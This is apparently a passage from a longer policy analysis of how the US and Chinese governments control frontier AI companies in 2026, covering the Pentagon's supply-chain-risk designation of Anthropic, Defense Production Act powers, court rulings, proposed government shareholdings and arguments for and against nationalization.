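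### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon originally accepted these limits, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

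In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the terms. Hegseth said he would use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic if it refused. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth did almost the opposite of what he had threatened, formally determining that using Claude in the department's systems created "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the government can hardly call a product a security risk and also claim that national defence depends on it.

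Anthropic's civilian market helps explain why it could refuse. The whole contract was worth about 1 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Power Jets had only one customer, so it could not refuse. But the Pentagon could also hurt Anthropic's civilian sales, because Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and many large companies that buy AI for civilian work have military contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

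### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the act gives the president two powers. The first is to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly, including for software. The second is to make a company accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for defence. Presidents used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely had to decide its limits.

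The legal answer therefore depends on what the Pentagon demands:

| Demand | The government's best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | The act clearly allows priority orders | Little |
| Supply Claude without the contract's limits on use | It is the same model on different terms | Anthropic sells no such service to anyone |
| Retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions | The act covers developing critical technology | A retrained model looks like a new product |

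The second demand was probably the one at issue. A federal regulation normally lets companies refuse priority orders for something they don't supply, so whether Anthropic could refuse depends largely on whether Claude without limits counts as a different product. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government here, though neither side is certain to win.

Forced retraining would be harder to defend. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law. Anthropic could also argue that making it train a model to express values the company rejects violates its freedom of speech. The courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

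The act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. That gives officials a lot of bargaining power before any judge rules, but in this case Anthropic didn't change its answer. Congress last extended the act through September 2026, so using it after that would require another extension.

### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using the company's products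 and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with it.

The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation and cause it to fail. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

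On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

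Excluding a supplier is nearly the opposite of taking it over, because the government gives up the technology instead of acquiring it. The Pentagon could do this because it had alternatives. By late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Britain, by contrast, had no substitute for Rolls-Royce's engines in 1971. The number of competing suppliers isn't one of the six variables, but it probably matters. If Anthropic had been the only company with a frontier model, Hegseth would have had a much stronger reason to carry out his first threat.

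### Proposals for government shares

In early June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies, and told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to the government, which might pay the returns to American households. White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year.

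Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US public funds, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50 percent. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart".

| Stake | OpenAI, at $850 billion | Anthropic, at its first-day value of $1.75 trillion |
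|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.5 billion | $87.5 billion |
| 50% | $425 billion | $875 billion |

Both proposals belong at step 3 because a 50% stake is not a majority. Even a slightly larger stake might not give the government control, since ordinary shareholders don't choose most of the directors at either company.

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for either proposal in June. A company can donate shares if its board and investors agree, but taking half of a company without its consent would need an act of Congress.

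The government does not appear to have taken a stake in any frontier lab since then. In the autumn, Zuckerman (2026) still treated the matter as undecided in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned shares would lose money if it damaged the companies, and might be more willing to rescue them.

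The government already owns shares in other technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. It did not ask for a seat on the board. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies $2.013 billion for quantum computing, also in return for shares. The stake in GlobalFoundries is reportedly 1 percent.

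In both cases the companies were getting money for expensive technology. Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, so it also fits the pattern of governments acquiring shares in strategic firms that are in financial trouble. By contrast, AI labs can raise far larger sums from private investors, and under the plan for them, companies would give shares to the public because they expected to become so valuable. None of the six variables captures that motive. The plan is closer to the pattern in the oil industry, where governments wanted a larger share when prices were high, but here one of the companies made the offer.

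### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has mostly preferred cooperation to new rules. A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it also told agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, a form of help that leaves the labs in private hands.

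On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the AI industry. Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Leaders of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding" (The American Bazaar, 2026, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*).

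Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump did not say what powers the task force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

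The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as the security of computer networks and essential services, the misuse of biology and of other technology with both civilian and military uses, and control of the models, including who is accountable for what they do. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

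Its most concrete job is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but announced no penalty. President Biden had tried a compulsory version, an order that used another part of the Defense Production Act to make labs report on their training runs and safety tests. Republicans called the order overreach, and the government later withdrew it.

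The Force therefore belongs at step 0 for now. Its leaders have more power in their other jobs, since the Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and Michael's department decides which AI the armed forces buy. If the Force recommends stricter control, using those powers would be the quickest way to impose it.

### China

China's government has more ways to control its AI companies, and it uses several of them without owning the companies outright. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow state rules on content. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, when it added content recommendation algorithms to its control list. A 2017 law requires organizations to support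 the intelligence services' work.

The Chinese state also buys small stakes that come with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Local governments also make more ordinary investments in AI companies. In 2025, state funds from Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

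Government stakes of 1 percent in ByteDance and 10 percent in Intel are both at step 3, but only the smaller one came with a board seat. The size of a government's shareholding is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

The two countries also differ in how far a company can resist the government. Anthropic defied the defence secretary and won one of its two court cases. A Chinese company would be much less likely to beat the central government in court, so officials there can often get what they want from a private owner, which may be why they have not needed to nationalize the leading labs.

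AI would score lower on need for secrecy in China than in the United States, because Chinese officials have let companies publish some of the country's best models for anyone to download. It would probably score the same in both countries on military importance and cost. Despite their differences in institutions and need for secrecy, neither government has so far taken majority ownership of its frontier AI companies, but two countries are too few to show that the technology itself is the reason.

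### The case for nationalization and the case against it

The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect the US government to control AI labs without owning them. Their view relies mainly on military importance and the need for secrecy, which give officials strong reasons to intervene, but rules and contracts can usually address both. Events in 2026 mostly fit this view, though they also suggest that control without ownership works better for stopping a company than for making it do something new. The government could stop Anthropic from selling a model abroad or to the Pentagon, but it didn't get Anthropic to supply Claude on the terms it wanted.

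Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, favor nationalizing the labs if investors abandon them. Their argument depends on the labs' need for large amounts of capital. A lab that could no longer pay for computing power would be cheap, and a government could buy its assets without taking on its debts, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. Taxpayers would then have to pay for the next generation of models. The government might get a useful company at a low price if investors had panicked while customers were still paying, but if customers had stopped paying, it would be buying a business that had failed to find a market.

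The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for seizing the labs because they are weapons. The American record only partly supports this argument from military importance, because the government leaves most of its weapons makers private and owns mainly nuclear weapons and the material for them. It also matters who would run a seized lab. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth could have removed the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance himself.

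That is a strong argument against nationalization for anyone who distrusts the executive branch. The counterargument is that nobody elected Amodei to decide how American forces may use AI. Both concerns are reasonable, and government ownership would settle the matter only by giving the decision to whichever officials were in charge. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead. A law on autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon whoever owned the labs, and he expects Anthropic would be far more comfortable selling to the armed forces with such a law in place.

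Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst and longtime critic of heavy regulation, opposes nationalization in every form. The best support for his position comes from the civilian market. American chip makers overtook the Pentagon's own chip programme because large commercial sales paid for their research, and a state-owned AI lab could lose many of its customers, especially abroad. His position is hardest to defend if a lab that the armed forces depend on is about to fail. A British government that disliked state ownership bought Rolls-Royce when it faced that problem. The United States would find it easier to avoid nationalization as long as several other labs could supply similar models.
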